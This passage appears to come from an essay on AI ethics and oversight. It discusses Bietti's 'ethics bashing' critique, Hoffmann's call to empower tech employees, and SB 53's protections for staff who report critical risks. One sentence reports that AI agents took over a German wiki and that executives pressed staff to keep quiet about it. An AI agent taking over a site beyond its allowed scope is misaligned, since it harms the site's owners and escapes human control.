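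Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, warned in 2020 that the backlash had led critics into the opposite mistake, which she called "ethics bashing": treating ethics itself as a corporate trick, although people also use moral reasoning to decide what a law should forbid. Her argument suggests that a body's guidance should be judged on its content, even if its funders paid for it for selfish reasons, but it does not defend any particular company's ethics board.

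Anna Lauren Hoffmann, a professor at the University of Washington, agreed with Crawford about outside oversight but also wanted to give more power to the many employees who were organising to make their companies behave better. SB 53 now gives employees some of that power by forbidding developers to retaliate against those who report potential critical risks to the state attorney general, and by letting employees ask a court to intervene. OpenAI's staff said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the agents that took over a German wiki. It is unclear whether the law would protect someone who reported such a limited incident, but it does protect employees who report more serious risks.
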